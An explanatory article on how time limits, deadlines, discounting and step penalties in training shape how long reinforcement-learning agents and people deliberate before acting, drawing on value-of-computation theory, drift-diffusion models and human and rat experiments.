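# How training time limits shape when and how long an agent chooses to think

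## What it means for an agent to choose to think

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and changes its behaviour to collect more reward. Some agents can do extra computation before they act. For example, a game-playing program may search through lines of play before it moves, and a language model may write out pages of working before it answers. This computation often improves the decision, but it takes time that the agent could have used for something else. So the agent has to learn how long to think as well as what to do.

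How long an agent thinks depends a good deal on how its training treated time. A designer may end every run after twenty seconds, reject late answers, reduce rewards that arrive later, subtract a penalty for each step, or cap the computation. These measures differ considerably in how much an agent loses by thinking a moment longer, so an agent that learns under one of them can pick up habits that make little sense under another.

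### A reinforcement-learning agent

Sokoban is a puzzle in which a player walks around a small warehouse and pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into the wrong corner is stuck and the puzzle can no longer be solved. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network on levels with four boxes. At each step the network receives a picture of the grid (the *state*) and picks one of four *actions*: up, down, left or right. The *reward* is −0.1 for every step, +1 for putting a box on a target, −1 for taking one off and +10 for finishing the level.

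An *episode* is one attempt at one level. It ends when the agent solves the level or reaches the time limit, which was 120 steps during evaluation. The *return* is the total reward over the episode. An agent that solves a level in 30 steps and never takes a box off its target earns 4 + 10 − 3 = 11. An agent that places three boxes, traps the fourth and wanders until the time limit earns 3 − 12 = −9.

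The *policy* is the rule that turns states into actions, and here it sits in the network's weights. The *value* of a state is the return that the agent can expect from there if it keeps to its policy. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes it as

$$V_\pi(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} R(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

where π is the policy, R(s, a) the reward for taking action a in state s, T the last step, and the 𝔼 an average over everything that chance might do. Many versions also multiply a reward that lies t steps away by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is a number below 1, so that later reward counts for less.

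Training mostly repeats two steps. The agent plays some episodes, then an algorithm adjusts the weights toward choices associated with higher returns. In *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior*, Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar (2024) ran eight million episodes of a maze task this way before freezing the weights. If a trained agent habitually stops to think, it is usually because the habit was associated with higher returns at some point during training.

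### Three ways to compute before acting

Deliberation, or thinking, is computation that changes what the agent will do next but does not itself earn reward or alter the outside world. Hanna and Corrado (2025) use nearly the same definition in *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* They point out that thinking in this sense is odd because training rewards results, and a thought can lead to reward only through the action that comes after it.

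Some of an agent's computation comes with its architecture. In the Sokoban network, three layers run three times for each move, so every move gets nine layers of processing, however hard the position is. Training can change what those layers compute but not how many there are. Jensen and colleagues describe the ordinary reinforcement-learning agent as having a constant thinking time of zero. The Thinker architecture is a borderline case. Its policy chooses planning steps as well as moves in the world, but it plans for a fixed number of steps before each move, so, as Hanna and Corrado observe, it learns how to think but not when.

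An agent can choose to think in the same way it chooses any other action. The maze agent that Jensen and colleagues built can either take a step or use its internal model of the maze to simulate a path of up to eight steps. A real step uses 400 milliseconds of the episode's time and a simulated path uses 120, so three simulations take slightly less time than one step. The researchers built in the ability to simulate, but the agent had to learn when and how often to use it.

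Reasoning in language models fits the same description. A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and reinforcement learning treats each token as an action. The tokens that the grader reads as the answer are ordinary actions, while the tokens of working that it discards are thoughts. Both come from the same vocabulary, so whether a token is a thought depends on where it falls in the output.

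An agent can also stall to gain time to think. The Sokoban network has no action for waiting, but Taufeeque and colleagues found that it sometimes walks in a small circle near the start of a level without touching a box. This gives it several more rounds of computation before a push it cannot undo. Walking does alter the world, but the agent ends up where it started, with the puzzle unchanged and its score a few tenths of a point lower.

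An agent can learn to simulate another path, write another paragraph of working or walk another lap, but it cannot learn to add a tenth layer, so using nine layers is not a choice.

### When one more step of thinking pays

Choosing an action takes computation, and computation takes time. Russell and Subramanian (1995) concluded from this that no agent in a nontrivial environment can be perfectly rational, meaning that it does the best possible thing at every instant. The most one can ask is that an agent use its thinking time well. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald gave that idea its standard form in 1991 with the *value of computation*, which is the expected improvement in the decision minus the loss from delaying it.

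*Learning to select computations* (Callaway, Gul and colleagues, 2017) restates the full definition of a computation's value. It is the improvement the agent can expect from doing that computation and then continuing in the best way, minus the cost of that computation and any later ones. Stopping has a value of zero, so when no computation has a positive value, the agent stops and takes the action that looks best.

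A thought is useful only if it might change the agent's choice. *Learning to select computations in recurrent neural circuits* (Chen, Callaway and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a person at a cinema deciding whether to buy popcorn. The person might remember how it tasted last time, picture the queue or recall the price. Someone who would buy it at any price gains nothing by recalling the price.

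*Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2014) describes a model with a case small enough to work by hand. The agent must pick one of two options. Option A is worth exactly 0.5. Option B is worth either 1 (a success) or 0 (a failure), and the agent considers every success rate between 0 and 1 equally likely. Without any thought, both options look worth 0.5. Before it picks, the agent may simulate B, and each simulation succeeds or fails at B's true rate.

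Half the time the first simulation succeeds. The agent's estimate of B then rises to 2/3 and it picks B. The other half of the time the estimate drops to 1/3 and it picks A, for 0.5. Its expected payoff is now

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\times\tfrac{2}{3} + \tfrac{1}{2}\times\tfrac{1}{2} \approx 0.583$$

which is 0.083 more than before. If a simulation costs 0.03, the value of the computation is about +0.053 and the agent should run it. If it costs 0.10, the value is about −0.017 and the agent should just choose.

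Suppose that the first simulation succeeded. If a second one fails, the estimate of B falls to exactly 0.5, level with A, so the agent gains nothing by switching. A second simulation is therefore not worth running on its own, however small the penalty for simulating. But if a third one failed too, the estimate would drop to 0.4, and the agent would do better by switching to A. Before penalties, the plan "simulate again, and once more if that fails" raises the expected payoff by 0.0167. With a penalty of 0.01 per simulation, the plan's average penalty is 0.0133, so the agent should keep thinking. With a penalty of 0.03, the average is 0.04, and the agent should stop.

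Hay and colleagues call a rule *myopic* if it weighs only the next computation. Such a rule tends to stop too early because it often takes more than one computation to change the agent's mind. They also prove that the best policy in this example never runs more than 0.25/c − 3 simulations, where c is the penalty for each simulation. This limit is 22 simulations when c is 0.01 and 47 when c is 0.005.

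Even the short-sighted version, which judges each computation as if it were the last, can do well in practice. *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (Russell and Wefald, 1989) showed that this assumption is untenable in general, but the paper's Othello program relied on it and still soundly beat alpha-beta, a standard search method, while examining significantly fewer positions. A refined program in *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control* (Russell, 2013) kept taking the search step with the highest net value until no step had a positive one, and then moved. Against an alpha-beta search six moves deep, it won six games and lost two, examining about 76,000 positions to its opponent's 4.6 million. Eight games are too few to say much about playing strength, but luck is unlikely to explain a sixtyfold difference in positions examined.

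The same decision to stop or go on is central to the drift-diffusion model, which psychologists use to describe quick choices by people and animals. In this model, evidence builds up until it reaches a threshold.

### What sets the price

Hay and colleagues assume a fixed penalty for each computation. *Finding the Time to Think* (Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues, 2026) points out that in standard reinforcement learning the environment waits for as long as the agent takes to think, so the penalty is zero. Thinking carries a penalty only once the designer makes time matter, and there are several ways to do that.

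| Constraint | What it is | What one more thinking step takes |
|---|---|---|
| Episode horizon | The number of steps or seconds after which the whole run ends | The reward the agent could have earned in that time before the end; nothing if it has no more reward to earn |
| Deadline | The last moment at which one particular answer or action still counts | Nothing while there is time to spare; the whole reward for that answer if the step runs past the deadline |
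| Discount factor (γ) | A number below 1 that multiplies reward for each step of delay | A fixed share, 1 − γ, of all the reward still to come |
| Step penalty | A fixed amount of reward subtracted for each step | The same amount every time, however much is at stake |
| Budget | The amount of time, search or tokens available | One unit that the agent cannot spend on a later thought; nothing if it would have had some left over |

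Discounting and a step penalty can treat the same delay very differently. With γ at 0.9, a one-step delay reduces the value of a reward of 10 by 1, and that of a reward of 0.5 by 0.05. A step penalty of 0.1 is a tenth of the first reduction and twice the second. Under either scheme, the agent can work out the effect of a delay without a clock. Under a deadline or a budget, the effect of the next thought depends on how much time has already passed. Hay and colleagues note that one can add such a limit to their model by making the time, or the amount of the budget used so far, part of the state. Without that information, the agent cannot tell whether another thought will carry no penalty or a ruinous one.

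A chess clock can impose two of these constraints at once. It gives each player a stock of time for the whole game, which runs down only while that player is deciding. The position on the board does not change during that time. The clock sets a budget, because a minute used on move ten is not available on move thirty. It also sets a deadline, because a player whose time runs out normally loses, however good their next move would have been.

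Muppidi and colleagues built versions of the board games Hex and Go in which every simulated line of play uses up one tick of the player's clock. In their main tests, an agent whose clock runs out keeps playing, but only with the moves its network suggests before any search. This removes most of the deadline but keeps the search budget. The researchers chose this design because merely avoiding a timeout had turned out to be too easy. The agent still has the harder task of deciding which moves to use its search on.

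### Why the learned amount need not be the best

An agent could in principle calculate the value of each computation before doing it, but that calculation itself takes a lot of thinking. According to Chen and colleagues, finding the best strategy for thinking takes so much computation that one of the founders of the field eventually gave up on the approach. Muppidi and colleagues face the same problem, since an agent that plans how long to plan uses up the time it is trying to save. They use a small network that takes the position as input and sets the amount of search in a single pass, which takes far less time than the search does.

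Learning replaces the calculation with a habit of thinking as much as has tended to help in similar situations. This habit is the agent's *deliberation policy*, a rule that maps its situation to a decision to think further or act. The policy takes little compute to use, but it isn't guaranteed to be right, and training may stop before the agent has learned all it could. Hanna and Corrado prove that in a formal model they call a thought MDP, an agent following the optimal policy never thinks, although it may well go through a stage of thinking while learning that policy.

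The habit also comes from the time limits used in training. If every training episode lasted twenty seconds, training never penalised a habit that works only at that length. The agent has had no practice with ten seconds or with sixty, and if its input includes no clock, it cannot notice that the limit has changed.

The network that Muppidi and colleagues trained adjusts how much it searches to the time available. In Hex, it chooses between 2, 8, 32 and 128 simulations for each move. With 300 ticks on the clock, enough for only two of the largest searches, it mostly chooses the smallest. With 4,100 ticks, enough for thirty-two of the largest, it spreads its choices much more evenly. But the researchers had trained it across many clock settings and given it the remaining time as an input. Training with only 4,100 ticks would have given it little incentive to learn to search less when time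 is short.

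## How long to deliberate when time has other uses

The drift-diffusion model specifies exactly how long to think, but only for one narrow kind of decision. In a typical experiment, a person watches a cloud of dots on a screen, where some dots move together to the left or right and the rest move at random. The person presses a key to report the direction, earns two cents for a correct answer, and waits for the next cloud. Deliberating here means watching the dots, and watching longer makes each answer more reliable but leaves time for fewer answers.

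### Evidence, noise and a threshold

The model boils the decision down to one number, x, which is the balance of evidence so far. It starts at zero, rises with evidence for "right" and falls with evidence for "left". For a cloud that really is moving right, Bogacz, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making*, write the change in x over a very short time dt as

$$dx = A\,dt + c\,dW$$

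The *drift*, A, is the average speed at which evidence for the correct answer builds up, and it is higher when more of the dots move together. The second term is noise, a random push up or down whose typical size depends on c. Without noise, x would move straight toward the correct answer and a brief look would be enough, but noise makes x wander, and it may well point to the wrong answer for a while.

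Waiting helps because drift adds up faster than noise does. After t seconds the drift has moved x by At, while the noise has typically moved it by c√t. If A and c are both 1, the two amounts are equal after one second, and after four seconds the drift has moved x twice as far as the noise typically has.

The person stops as soon as x reaches +z or −z, and answers "right" in the first case and "left" in the second. The number z is the stopping threshold. The share of wrong answers (ER) and the average decision time (DT) are then

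$$ER = \frac{1}{1+e^{2Az/c^2}} \qquad\qquad DT = \frac{z}{A}\tanh\!\left(\frac{Az}{c^2}\right)$$

Raising the threshold reduces errors but slows decisions, and each percentage point of error takes longer to remove than the last. With A and c at 1, a threshold of 1 takes 0.76 seconds on average and lowers the error rate from 50% to 12%. Raising the threshold to 2 adds another 1.17 seconds and lowers the error rate by only ten more percentage points.

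This way of stopping comes from statistics. During the Second World War, George Barnard and Abraham Wald independently worked out a test that keeps collecting samples until the evidence for one of two hypotheses is strong enough. Among all tests with the same error rates, it needs the fewest samples on average. The drift-diffusion model is the continuous version, so no other stopping rule reaches the same accuracy faster on average. That holds when every question is equally hard and the person may take as long as they like. When there is a deadline, the best threshold falls as time runs out, as *Speed accuracy trade-off under response deadlines* (Karşılar, Simen and colleagues, 2014) explains.

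Some physical evidence also supports the model. Bogacz and colleagues describe recordings that Michael Shadlen and William Newsome made from monkeys judging which way dots were moving. Certain neurons fired faster and faster as the monkey watched, and the moment they reached a fixed rate predicted its response.

### The best threshold

Nothing so far settles what z should be. That depends on what the person wants, and in a session of fixed length someone who wants money should try to get as many correct answers per second as possible. This is the *reward rate*:

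$$RR = \frac{1-ER}{DT + D}$$

D is all the time in a trial not spent deciding, such as the time it takes to press the key and the wait for the next cloud. *Learning to maximize reward rate* (2014) compares the problem to shopping. Someone who pays more for a stylish coat has less money left for everything else, so it makes sense to get the most value per unit of money or, in this case, the most reward per unit of time.

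The algebra is easier with the fraction turned upside down, which gives the average time per correct answer. With A and c at 1, it works out as

$$\frac{DT + D}{1-ER} = z + D + (D - z)\,e^{-2z}$$

Setting the slope of this expression to zero gives the condition for the best threshold:

$$e^{2z} - 1 = 2\,(D - z)$$

As z increases from zero, the left side rises from zero and the right side falls from 2D, so they cross exactly once and there is exactly one best threshold. For other values of A and c, the condition is $e^{2Az/c^2} - 1 = 2(A^2/c^2)(D - z/A)$. Neither equation has a simple solution, but both are easy to solve numerically.

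Suppose seeing the dots and pressing the key take 0.3 seconds in total, and the next cloud appears one second after each answer. D is then 1.3 seconds. If the wait is five seconds instead, D is 5.3 seconds.

| | D = 1.3 seconds | D = 5.3 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Best threshold | 0.484 | 1.118 |
| Average decision time | 0.22 seconds | 0.90 seconds |
| Errors | 27.5% | 9.6% |
| Correct answers per minute | 28.7 | 8.7 |
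| Correct answers per minute from guessing at once | 23.1 | 5.7 |

The dots are equally hard to read in both cases, but with the longer wait the person should deliberate four times as long and make about a third as many errors. An extra tenth of a second lengthens a 1.5-second trial by nearly 7%, but a 6.2-second trial by less than 2%. Getting each answer right also matters more when chances to answer are rare. An agent that learned its threshold with one wait and kept it with the other would earn less than it could.

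The best threshold shrinks toward zero as D does, because half of all blind guesses are correct and someone who can guess at an unlimited rate has no reason to look at the dots. As D grows, the best threshold rises without limit, but only logarithmically.

Many experiments add an extra wait after a wrong answer. One might expect this to matter only as often as errors happen, but Bogacz and colleagues show that it affects the best threshold as much as a wait of the same length after every answer. Call the extra wait P. The time outside deciding, per correct answer, is then

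$$\frac{D + P\cdot ER}{1-ER} = \frac{D+P}{1-ER} - P$$

The final P does not depend on the threshold, so only the sum D + P affects the choice. The best threshold is therefore the same whether the person waits two seconds after every answer or waits half a second after every answer and another 1.5 seconds after errors, although the person earns more under the second arrangement.

An agent that incurred a fixed penalty for each second of deliberation, like the fixed penalty per simulation that Hay and colleagues assumed, would weigh that penalty against the harm of a mistake and deliberate for just as long whether the next question came in one second or in five. In principle, experimenters could therefore tell the two kinds of agent apart by varying the wait.

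### Easy questions and hopeless ones

In the drift-diffusion model, harder questions deserve more thought only up to a certain difficulty. In the following figures, the noise is 1, D is 1.3 seconds, and the drift varies.

| Drift | Best average decision time | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (almost no signal) | 0.004 seconds | 49.7% |
| 1 | 0.22 seconds | 27.5% |
| 1.4 | 0.25 seconds | 18% |
| 3 | 0.15 seconds | 4.5% |
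| 10 (very clear) | 0.03 seconds | 0.4% |

Deliberation should be longest when the signal is neither very clear nor almost absent, because more time then substantially improves accuracy. When the signal is very clear, the person needs to watch only briefly to decide. When there is almost no signal, watching teaches them almost nothing, so it is better to guess and move on.

Bogacz and colleagues turn this into a prediction that contains no drift, noise or threshold at all:

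$$\frac{DT}{D} = \left[\frac{1}{ER\,\ln\frac{1-ER}{ER}} + \frac{1}{1-2\,ER}\right]^{-1}$$

Here D includes any extra wait after errors. The curve is zero at both ends, where the person makes no errors or only guesses. It peaks at an error rate of about 18%, where the best decision time is about a fifth of D. Experimenters can measure a person's errors and decision times and check whether the point lies on the curve. If the point is above the curve, the person is deliberating for too long.

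An agent that thinks longer whenever a question looks harder will therefore waste the most time on questions it cannot answer. To do better, it has to judge whether more thought is likely to help.

### The price of a second

At the best threshold, a little more deliberation raises accuracy at the same rate per second as the person gets correct answers overall. With D at 1.3 seconds, the person gets about 0.48 correct answers per second, so another tenth of a second is worth spending only if it raises the chance of being right by at least 4.8 percentage points. With D at 5.3 seconds, the rate is 0.15, so the same tenth of a second has to add only 1.5 points. The average reward rate is therefore what economists call the *opportunity cost* of a second of deliberation, meaning what the person gives up by not using that second for something else.

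Niv, Daw and colleagues (2006), in *Tonic dopamine*, developed the idea for animals that choose how fast to act. Their simulated rat lives in a box with a lever and a food tray. At each point it picks an action, such as pressing the lever or grooming, and also how long to take over it. Hurrying takes effort, and the model makes that effort inversely proportional to the time taken, τ. Dawdling uses up time in which the rat could have been earning food, and this loss is τ multiplied by the average reward rate, R. If speed has no other effect, the rat should minimise

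$$\frac{v}{\tau} + R\,\tau \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad \tau = \sqrt{v/R}$$

where v says how tiring it is to hurry. If rewards become four times as plentiful, the rat should take half as long over everything it does.

Real rats do things faster when they are hungry, even things that have nothing to do with getting food. The model helps to explain why. Hunger makes each pellet worth more, which raises the average reward rate, so the rat forgoes more reward with each second it spends grooming and should finish quickly and get back to the lever.

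Niv and colleagues were writing about the speed of movement, but thinking takes time too, so each second of it should count as the same amount of lost reward. An agent can estimate that loss from a running average of its own rewards, without knowing what in particular it is missing. One drawback is that the average reflects the recent past, so if rewards suddenly become scarce, the agent will keep hurrying until the average falls.

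Niv and colleagues also propose that the brain tracks this average through its background level of dopamine. This proposal is less secure. *Dopamine Manipulation Affects Response Vigor Independently of Opportunity Cost* (2016) reports a test on healthy volunteers in which changing dopamine affected how vigorously they responded, independently of opportunity cost. The argument about the value of time doesn't depend on whether dopamine tracks the average.

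### Whether people find the best threshold

People don't calculate the best threshold while watching the dots, so they have to find a good one by trial and error. Bogacz and colleagues describe a simple way to do this. The learner nudges the threshold up or down, then repeats the change after a reward or reverses it after an error. In experiments by In Jae Myung and Jerome Busemeyer, people partly followed this rule and ended up near the best threshold, but it took them hundreds of trials.

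In *Acquisition of decision making criteria*, Balci, Simen and colleagues (2010) gave people far more practice than that. Seventeen adults answered questions about moving dots for an hour a day over 13 to 15 days, earning two cents for each correct answer. They worked in five-minute blocks. In each block the share of dots moving together was 0%, 4%, 8%, 16% or 32%, and the wait between trials averaged one second.

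At first the participants took too long at every level of difficulty. After about five sessions, their decision times in the three clearest conditions were close to the ideal curve and stayed there, even though they could have kept getting faster. In the last sessions they earned about 98% of the maximum possible for people with their eyesight and reflexes. They became better at reading the dots over the two weeks, but their accuracy hardly changed because they used the improvement to answer sooner.

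Participants did much worse with the two faintest signals, earning about 90% of the maximum in the 4% condition and 78% in the 0% condition. When all the dots move at random, the best response is to guess instantly, but many participants kept looking. The researchers had not told them that some blocks contained no signal, so they could reasonably have blamed lack of practice for their failure to find one.

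Participants also seem to have used a single threshold for the three clearest conditions instead of setting one for each, and this barely reduced their earnings. Near its peak, the reward rate changes little as the threshold changes. In the example with D at 1.3 seconds, a threshold of 0.684 is about 40% too high but reduces earnings by only 2%. Participants therefore get very weak feedback for correcting such errors.

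Most experiments of this kind have found that people are too cautious. Evans, Bennett and Brown (2018), in *Optimal or not; depends on the task*, suspected that the experiments were partly responsible. Nearly all used short waits between questions, for which the best threshold is low, so people had much more room to be too careful than too hasty. The researchers designed a slower task, in which the next question came 0.8 seconds after a correct answer and 2.6 seconds after a wrong one. They analysed the results of 79 students, who each answered 1,200 questions online and were told to score as many points per minute as possible.

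The students began too cautiously, as in earlier studies, but by the second half of the experiment their average threshold was about right. This was largely because individual students' mistakes in the two directions cancelled out. In that half, 24 students were best described as too cautious, 24 as too hasty and 21 as having roughly the best threshold. The other ten did not fit any of these descriptions well.

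Evans and colleagues also suggest that the good average may reflect a preferred level of caution that is hard to shift. A slower task would then bring the best threshold closer to the one people already use, even if they hadn't adapted. Two earlier studies varied the wait and found that people came closer to the ideal when it was longer, but a fixed habit could produce that pattern too. The evidence that animals adjust to the wait is a little more direct. In *Strategically managing learning during perceptual decision making*, Masís, Chapman and colleagues (2023) cite earlier work in which rats took longer to decide when the penalty wait became longer.

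When the quality of the evidence changes, people may be more flexible than these results suggest. Drugowitsch, DeAngelis and colleagues (2015), in *Tuning the speed-accuracy trade-off to maximize reward rate in multisensory decision-making*, reanalysed decisions that drew on more than one sense. They found that people earned rewards at a near-optimal rate and could rapidly change how they balanced speed and accuracy from trial to trial.

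### Caring about being right

Perhaps people who deliberate too long are not making a mistake at all. They may just care about being right as well as about the money. Todd Maddox and Corey Bohil suggested in 1998 that people strike a compromise between the two, and pointed out that feedback in experiments often draws more attention to errors than to earnings. Bogacz and colleagues write one version of the idea as

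$$RR_m = \frac{(1-ER) - q\cdot ER}{DT + D}$$

where q is how much an error hurts, compared with the pleasure of a correct answer. If q is zero, this is the ordinary reward rate.

In the example with D at 1.3 seconds, suppose that an error feels like losing half a reward, so that q is 0.5. The best threshold then rises from 0.484 to about 0.756. The person spends 0.48 seconds on each decision instead of 0.22, makes errors 18% of the time instead of 27.5%, and gives up less than 4% of the money. Because this loss is so small, even a mild dislike of errors could explain a good deal of slowness.

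Balci and colleagues estimated q for their participants in each session. It was clearly above zero at the start and fell with practice until it was statistically indistinguishable from zero. If a dislike of errors caused the early slowness, two weeks of paid practice mostly removed that dislike, at least when the dots carried a clear signal. Participants remained slow with faint signals to the end.

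Another possibility is that people want the money but have a poor sense of time. To find the best threshold, they have to know roughly how long the waits are. If they are unsure, a threshold that is too high is safer than one that is too low. In the same example, setting it 0.4 too high reduces earnings by 7%, while setting it 0.4 too low reduces them by 13%. People who judge time poorly should therefore err toward a high threshold, and to an observer this looks the same as a preference for accuracy.

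Participants in Balci and colleagues' study also reproduced a one-second interval in a separate task, and those who did so less consistently tended to deliberate for longer than they should have. Differences in timing accounted for 45% of the variation between people, and adding q brought the figure to 88%. But the researchers calculated q from the same deviations they were trying to explain, so it was bound to fit well, and there were only 17 participants. The timing result is more informative because it comes from a separate task, but timing and q overlap so much that the study can't really separate their contributions to the slowness.

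All of these comparisons use the best fixed threshold as the standard. *Of monkeys and men* (2015) notes that it is unclear how people would compare with a threshold that changes during the decision, although such a threshold may add little reward.

### Slowing down to learn

There may also be a good reason to start slowly. Masís and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice quiz on a subject one knows nothing about. Guessing as fast as possible scores the most points per minute. But someone who will take the quiz many times should go slowly enough to remember the questions and their answers, because later scores depend on it.

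In one study, 26 rats learned to tell two objects apart on a screen. A rat licked a central port to see an object, then licked left or right to answer. It got water if it was correct and had to wait if it was wrong. Once trained, 15 of the 26 earned more than 99% of the reward possible for an animal with their eyesight. Early in training, however, the rats took much longer to answer than was best for getting water as fast as possible. One typical rat gave up more than 20% of its possible reward rate at the start.

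To see whether this could make sense, the researchers built a version of the drift-diffusion model in which practice raises the ratio of signal to noise. Near the start, when the rat is right about half the time, the speed of learning and the reward rate are roughly

$$\text{learning speed} \propto \frac{DT}{DT + D} \qquad\qquad RR \approx \frac{1/2}{DT + D}$$

Spending more time on each decision speeds up learning but lowers the immediate reward rate. If D is 1.3 seconds, increasing deliberation from 0.2 to 1.3 seconds makes learning almost four times as fast and reduces the immediate reward rate by 42%. In simulations, an agent that always maximised its current reward rate stayed unskilled for a long time and earned less total reward than agents that took longer over their early decisions.

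Masís and colleagues then tested this on 12 trained rats with a new pair of objects. They required seven rats to respond more slowly than their own average and five to respond more quickly. The slow group learned faster. It earned less at first but overtook the fast group about halfway through, and it was heading for a higher total by the end. The groups were small, and slower rats also get a longer look at each object, which would improve their accuracy even if they had learned nothing extra. The researchers corrected for this by using the drift-diffusion model to estimate how well each rat could see the difference, so the result depends on the model's accuracy. They acknowledge that it remains unclear whether the model describes what the brain does.

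A further experiment tested whether rats slow down only when there is something to learn. Sixteen rats saw new objects that were plainly visible. They slowed down for many sessions and then returned to their usual speed as they mastered the task. Eight others saw objects so transparent that there was little or nothing to tell apart. They slowed down for about half a session and then became faster than usual, which is the right response when taking longer would barely help, if at all.

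This rules out some simpler explanations. A rat that was cautious by habit would not have sped up when the objects were transparent. A rat that slowed down after every mistake would not have sped up either, since rats in that group were wrong half the time throughout.

A fairly simple rule reproduces both patterns in the model. The agent starts with a high threshold whenever the objects are new, then gradually moves it toward the value that gives the best reward rate at its current skill. In simulation, this rule earned 99% as much reward as the best possible schedule. An agent could follow that schedule only if it knew from the start how long the task would last and how good it would eventually become.

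## What a deadline adds

In the experiments described so far, people could take as long as they liked over each answer, and the only drawback of deliberating was that it took time they could have spent on the next question. A deadline affects deliberation differently.

Suppose a person has exactly four seconds to judge a cloud of dots, and the next cloud appears when those four seconds are over, however early they answer. They know when the time will run out, and watching the dots takes no effort. With drift and noise both at 1, they would be right 84% of the time if they went with the balance of evidence after one second, and 98% if they waited the full four. Answering early gains them nothing, so they should keep watching until the last moment.

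A deadline alone is therefore no reason to answer early. The person needs another reason, such as a disadvantage to waiting, doubt about when the deadline will come, or a poor sense of time.

### Working backward from the last sample

A small example shows how a deadline combines with a penalty for waiting. An agent must choose between two answers that are initially equally likely to be correct. It can take samples of evidence, each of which points to the correct answer with probability 0.7 and reduces the reward by 0.03. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns nothing. The probability that an answer is correct depends only on its *lead*, which is how many more samples favour it than the other answer. This probability is 0.7 at a lead of one and 0.845 at a lead of two.

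The agent can find the best rule by *backward induction*, which means solving the last decision first and using the result to solve the one before it. Suppose it has a lead of one and can take only one more sample. If it stops, it earns 0.70 on average. If it goes on, the sample will raise the lead to two 58% of the time and cancel it the other 42%, so the agent can expect

$$0.58\times 0.845 + 0.42\times 0.5 - 0.03 = 0.67$$

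This last sample cannot improve the choice. It either favours the answer the agent was already going to give or leaves a tie, in which case both answers are equally good. The agent would lose 0.03 by taking the sample and gain nothing, so it should stop.

Now suppose that two samples are left. If the next one cancels the lead, the agent can use the other to break the tie. A tie with one sample left is worth 0.70 − 0.03 = 0.67 instead of 0.50, so going on is worth

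$$0.58\times 0.845 + 0.42\times 0.67 - 0.03 = 0.741$$

This is more than 0.70, so the agent should take another sample.

| Samples left | Stopping at a lead of one | Going on from a lead of one | Lead at which to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.670 | One |
| 2 | 0.700 | 0.741 | Two |
| 4 | 0.700 | 0.759 | Two |
| No limit | 0.700 | 0.771 | Two |

The agent should never wait for a lead of three, because stopping at a lead of two is worth 0.845 and continuing is worth at most 0.841, even with no limit on samples.

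If sampling carried no penalty, stopping and continuing would both be worth exactly 0.70 in the one-sample case. The agent would never gain by stopping early, just like the person with four seconds to watch the dots. It could stop without loss only once its lead was too big for the remaining samples to overturn.

The more often an agent runs out of time, the more a clock helps it. Suppose an agent always waits for a lead of two and earns nothing if it runs out of time. If it can take only two samples, it fails to answer 42% of the time and earns 0.43 on average, compared with 0.67 if it answered after one sample. If it can take ten, it runs out of time on only 1.3% of questions, so a clock would hardly help.

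### A deadline that could come at any moment

Frazier and Yu (2008), in *Sequential Hypothesis Testing under Stochastic Deadlines*, worked out what an agent should do when it is unsure when the deadline will come. The uncertainty may lie in the world or in the agent's own sense of time. In their model a wrong answer costs 1, each unit of time costs c, and running out of time costs d. The agent should minimise

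$$P(\text{wrong but in time}) + c\,\mathbb{E}[\tau] + d\,P(\text{too late})$$

where τ is the time at which the agent answers or the deadline arrives, whichever comes first.

They proved that the best threshold never rises as time passes if the chance that time runs out in the next moment, given that it hasn't yet, never falls. This condition holds for a deadline at a known time and for one drawn from a normal, uniform or exponential distribution.

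The proof compares two agents with the same evidence, one of which is a step later in time. The earlier agent can copy any plan the later one has for continuing to deliberate, and the plan works at least as well because the earlier agent's deadline is no more pressing. So if more deliberation is worthwhile for the later agent, it is also worthwhile for the earlier one.

An uncertain deadline can justify early answers even when waiting carries no penalty. In the sampling example, suppose samples carry no penalty, but the deadline is equally likely to fall at any of thirty moments, one for each sample. An agent still sampling at the deadline earns nothing. The next sample has a one in thirty chance of being too late at the start, and an even chance when two moments remain. Backward induction gives a falling threshold. The agent should wait for a lead of two while at least thirteen moments remain,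 and accept a lead of one after that. If it is tied with fewer than four moments left, it should guess. This rule earns about 0.75 on average. An agent that knew it had exactly fifteen samples would use them all and be right 95% of the time.

Without the condition, the threshold may not keep falling. If a phone call will interrupt a decision either at noon or at five, the threshold should drop as noon approaches, but it can go back up once noon has passed. Frazier and Yu also assume that d, the loss from running out of time, is at least 0.5, which is the expected loss from a blind guess. If d is smaller than that, an agent with little evidence may prefer to wait for the deadline, and the threshold may rise toward the end.

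Frazier and Yu also claim, too strongly, that if the deadline is certain to come eventually, the two thresholds must meet at some point, so that the agent answers regardless of the evidence. If the chance of running out of time is the same at every moment, as with discounting, the agent faces the same problem however long it has waited, so its best threshold stays constant. This doesn't affect the main theorem, which is only that the threshold never rises.

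In the simulations, each sample had a 55% chance of pointing the right way, and the deadline came after about 40 samples. The thresholds narrowed smoothly and met just before the deadline. A less certain deadline brought them closer together and made them narrow sooner. A harsher penalty for lateness also made them narrow sooner, but this effect grew only roughly with the logarithm of the penalty, because very early deadlines were so unlikely.

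A poor sense of time has the same effect as an unpredictable deadline. Karşılar and colleagues use 12% as the typical error when people reproduce an interval. If the deadline is one second, someone with that error who aims for exactly one second will be late half the time, and must aim for about 0.81 seconds to be late only one time in forty. People who judge time poorly should therefore err toward answering too early when there is a deadline, because an answer that comes slightly too late earns nothing, although without a deadline they should err toward deliberating too long.

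### Falling thresholds without a deadline

A threshold may also fall for reasons unrelated to deadlines. A fixed threshold is best when every question is equally hard, but an agent often doesn't know how hard a question is. Suppose half of all questions give samples that are right 70% of the time, and the other half give samples no better than coin flips. An agent that is tied after two samples should think it 46% likely that the samples are informative. If it is still tied after twenty, that probability falls to 15%. More samples are then much less likely to help, so the agent should be willing to answer on weaker evidence.

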